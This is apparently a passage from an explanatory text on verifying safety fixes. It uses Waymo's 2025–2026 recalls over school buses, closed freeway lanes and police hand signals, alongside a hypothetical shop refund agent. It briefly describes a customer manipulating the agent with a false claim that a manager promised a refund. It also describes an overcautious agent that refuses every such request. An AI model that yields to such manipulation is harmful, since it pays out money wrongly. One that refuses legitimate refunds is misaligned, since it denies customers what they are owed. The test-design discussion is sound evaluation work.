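Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after validation it described as successful, and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

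Waymo cars continued to pass stopped buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 cases by late January 2026, some of them after the update.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. This account is preliminary and comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was right to stop, but the human check made the outcome worse. A clerk could do the same by overruling a correct refusal, so the shop should count the mistakes clerks introduce as well as those they catch. Five other vehicles also passed the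 bus, so a car could be better than the drivers around it and still break the law.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

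Neither fact shows whether the update worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the update, even though the monthly number had fallen from ten to three. Citations can also miss violations, because somebody has to record and report each one. Schools close in summer, so the cars had little chance to fail in some of the months since March.

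A better measure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car breaks the law. Blad reports that Peña told a local news station that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, ten weeks without a violation would be good evidence of a violation rate below 1 in 10,000. The measure should include violations from any cause, since a correct software fix would not have prevented the remote worker's mistake.

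### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, quotes its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Construction zones were one of the difficult parts:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
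| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. |
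| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involved closed lanes. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the operating conditions. |
| 9 November | Three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. |
| 10 and 11 November | Waymo added restrictions, and California banned its driverless cars from freeways. |

The account of events up to June comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In it, Waymo said its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update was meant to correct both problems and make a car slow down when it might be in a construction zone.

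Waymo filed a second recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it covered 4,488 vehicles and that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. Waymo says the 11 incidents since 1 October caused no collisions or injuries. That is weak evidence that such incidents are harmless, because 11 in a row could pass without a collision even if nearly one in four such incidents caused one.

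Waymo's 6 November restriction was supposed to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. Three days later, three cars entered closed lanes. These may not be three independent failures, since the cars could all have met the same closure. But the stated aim included no numerical target for judging whether the restriction worked. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the filings, describes the further restrictions that Waymo added on 10 and 11 November.

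California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions Waymo took after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states. The company could still run freeway tests with specialists at the wheel.

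A ban on freeways is easier to enforce than a rule against entering closed lanes. The company knows which roads are freeways, but avoiding closed lanes requires a current map of closures or cars that recognise the cones, and its cars had not recognised them reliably. Similarly, the shop can easily exclude orders above $500 from the refund agent's work, but it would have to identify dishonest customers before it could exclude them.

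Waymo's other November recall concerned police hand signals. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop at an intersection. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the way ahead looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came from behind an obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that updates began in mid-September and finished in early November. According to Tiền Phong, the software did not keep applying the order to stop once the officer was out of sight. The fault resembles one in Uber's test car, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

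A test that only checked whether the car recognised a stop signal would have missed this fault. Testers could instead hide the officer for different lengths of time, replace one officer with another, or have the officer wave the car on after reappearing. The last test is important because a car that never moved again would pass the first two.

### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo's main reply to criticism is that its cars are much safer than human drivers. It claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR says analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the broader claim that the cars are safer. By November 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

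There is also some evidence of improvement. In its own analysis of federal data, the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled the year before, but the company had put more cars on the road.

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo described the November recalls as "standard steps" in improving its technology as it expands. Recalls show that the company finds and reports faults, and a company with no recalls might be worse at finding faults.

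The overall record is good evidence about whether a city is better off with Waymo's cars than with the human drivers they replace, but it can't show whether a particular fix works. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary streets, since Waymo had driven 100 million miles before it opened freeway rides to the public. A car could be very safe on average and still be dangerous to road workers, just as the refund agent averaged 90% but did poorly in Spanish.

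### How to test a fix

Suppose the refund agent pays $640 to a customer who falsely claims that a manager promised a refund. The developers add an instruction to check the order record for such promises. The shop should try to reproduce the failure before relying on the change, by running the old version on the same message and records. Suppose the old version pays in ten of 50 runs, or 20%. If the developers then tried the new version only five times, it would have a 33% chance of passing every run even if the instruction had no effect. Fifty runs without a wrongful refund would be much stronger evidence that the fix works.

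Next, someone other than the developers should write variants of the message. The customer might mention a supervisor, cite a forged reference number, write in Spanish or mention the promise only after being refused. Some variants should include a real promise in the order record, so that the correct decision is to pay. Without these variants, an agent that refused everyone who mentioned a manager would appear to work perfectly.

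The shop should then re-run its old tests, including the 5,000 requests used to check for severe failures, and compare the two versions request by request. If the score on the 200 ordinary requests rises from 180 to 184, the new version may have corrected 12 old mistakes and made eight new ones. The shop needs to read those eight because a change can break behaviour that used to work, as a change to prediction did in Waymo's school-bus fault.

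Finally, the shop should decide before the update how it will measure success. It might require a wrong-payment rate below 1% on requests that mention a promise from staff. By the rule of three, the new version would need to handle about 300 such requests without a wrong payment to show this. The shop should also set a date for checking the result. As in the trials, it should start with a small share of customers and decide in advance what would make it go back to the old version.

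### Competition and the cost of delay

A company that fears losing customers to a rival has a reason to lower its pass mark or shorten a test. Some companies openly allow for this. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

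California state senator Dave Cortese similarly accused Waymo of taking a "tremendous risk" in trying to expand as quickly as possible, according to Baron. Neither example proves that competition caused a bad release, and the reported shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a company under intense competition can still withhold a model.

The argument against waiting is that delay can also kill people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND used a model to compare releasing self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Earlier release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because the cars improved with use.

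Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from withdrawing its cars. They were driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR. At the rates RAND used in 2016, human drivers would injure between one and two people over that distance. If Waymo's cars caused 80% fewer injuries, withdrawing all of them for ten weeks would lead to about 12 more injuries. Most AI systems have no such benefit to weigh against their risks. If the refund agent's release is delayed, the shop's clerks keep handling the requests, and the main cost is their wages.

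The argument that delaying release causes harm depends on knowing that the system is safer than what it would replace. A company that weakens its tests to release sooner also weakens the evidence for that claim. The argument is stronger against withdrawing a whole system than against restricting only the part that failed. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets during the freeway ban, so most of whatever safety benefit they offer probably remained.

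The shop can reduce the pressure by estimating the cost of delay when it sets its limits, before it has a launch date to protect. A regulator can go further by taking the decision away from the company. In California, Waymo can't return to driverless freeway trips until it gives the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, whatever its competitors do.
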